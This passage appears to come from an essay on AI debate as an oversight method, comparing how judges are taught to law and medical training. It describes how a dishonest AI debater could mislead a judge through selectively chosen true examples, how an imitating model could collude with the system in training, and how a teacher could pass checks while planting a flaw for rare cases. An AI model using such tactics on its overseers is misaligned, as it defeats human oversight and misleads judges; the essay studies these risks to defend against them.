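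The developer could hold trial debates to look for systematic errors in the judges' verdicts. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. It is unclear how small the errors need to be. Judges might do better if they had suitable tools, or if debaters could block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong.

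The imitating model could also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. The model doesn't have to be superhuman, so the developer might be able to show that it can't do this. A developer who trained the human judges would presumably have to update the model too, or it would keep imitating how they judged before the training.

The sketch avoids the worst concept gaps by covering only a slightly superhuman system and research questions that don't involve value judgements. Even then, it acknowledges that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A radiologist's knowledge is like this. Training judges on examples could help, provided someone can supply the right ones.

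### When the debaters teach the judge

If only the debaters have a concept, they are the obvious source of examples. But a debater who teaches the judge before a debate also chooses the framework the judge will use to assess it. A dishonest debater in OpenAI's physics debates could do a lot of damage just by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, and one who had taught the judge for a week beforehand could do much more.

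Teaching can mislead the judge without including any false statements. Suppose that 90 percent of malignant shadows have ragged edges, and a debater wants to convince the judge that a smooth-edged shadow is malignant. The debater could teach the judge with a hundred real scans of malignant shadows, half of them smooth-edged. Every label would be correct, but the judge would think smooth-edged malignant shadows are more common than they are.

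One response is to have both debaters teach the judge. The other debater could show its own hundred scans, and the judge would notice that smooth edges were much less common in them. The two sides could then agree to draw a hundred scans at random. This is similar to hearing a patent tutorial from each side. Using two teachers works much less well if the debaters are copies of the same AI system and share a mistaken idea, because both will teach it sincerely. And if they teach incompatible frameworks, the judge may understand both and still not know which to use.

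The judge could also test the concept against something they can observe. After a week of lessons, the judge could classify a random sample of new scans and then compare those answers with the biopsy results. If the judge does well, the lessons were probably useful, even if the teacher was untrustworthy. If two teachers disagree, each can train a separate group of judges, and we can see which group does better.

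A clever teacher might still pass this test dishonestly by teaching a concept that gives the right answer for every common kind of shadow and the wrong one for a rare kind, then relying on the rare kind in the debate. The judge who wrongly thought that 15 was prime had a concept with the same kind of flaw. Some questions also can't safely be settled by waiting for the outcome, such as whether an AI system will sabotage its developer.

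Another precaution is to teach the concept before anyone knows what the dispute will be. A debater who doesn't know whether it will have to defend a smooth shadow or a ragged one has less reason to slant the lessons. Cross-examiners in debate use the same idea when they ask for a definition before the debater knows which premise is under attack. But some lessons would help a dishonest system in almost any dispute, such as teaching judges that long, technical arguments are usually sound.

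### How law school compares

Law school meets more of these conditions than any of the courts' other ways of teaching a judge. Judges usually study law many years before a case begins, under many teachers who have no stake in the case and often disagree with each other. Both advocates had much the same education, so they can tell when the judge is relying on something learned in law school and argue that it doesn't apply.

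A neutral teacher has no reason to favour one party but can still teach a mistake that affects both, as may have happened in the economics course for federal judges.

For concepts that people already have, judges in AI debate could get shared training fairly close to what law school provides. Medical schools, for example, could train the judges of debates about scans without relying on any AI system to decide what to teach. Concepts that only the newest AI systems have are harder to teach, because an older system may not know them and a copy of a debater would not be an independent teacher.

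The AlphaZero study suggests a partial solution. Schut and colleagues found the concepts in AlphaZero's network themselves, rather than asking it to explain them, and chose the puzzles with their own method. AlphaZero therefore had no opportunity to slant the lessons to favour one side of a dispute. It still supplied the answers to the puzzles, however, and an AI system that knew about the method might be able to interfere with it. The researchers also had trouble putting the concepts into words and warned that their descriptions might not fully capture them.
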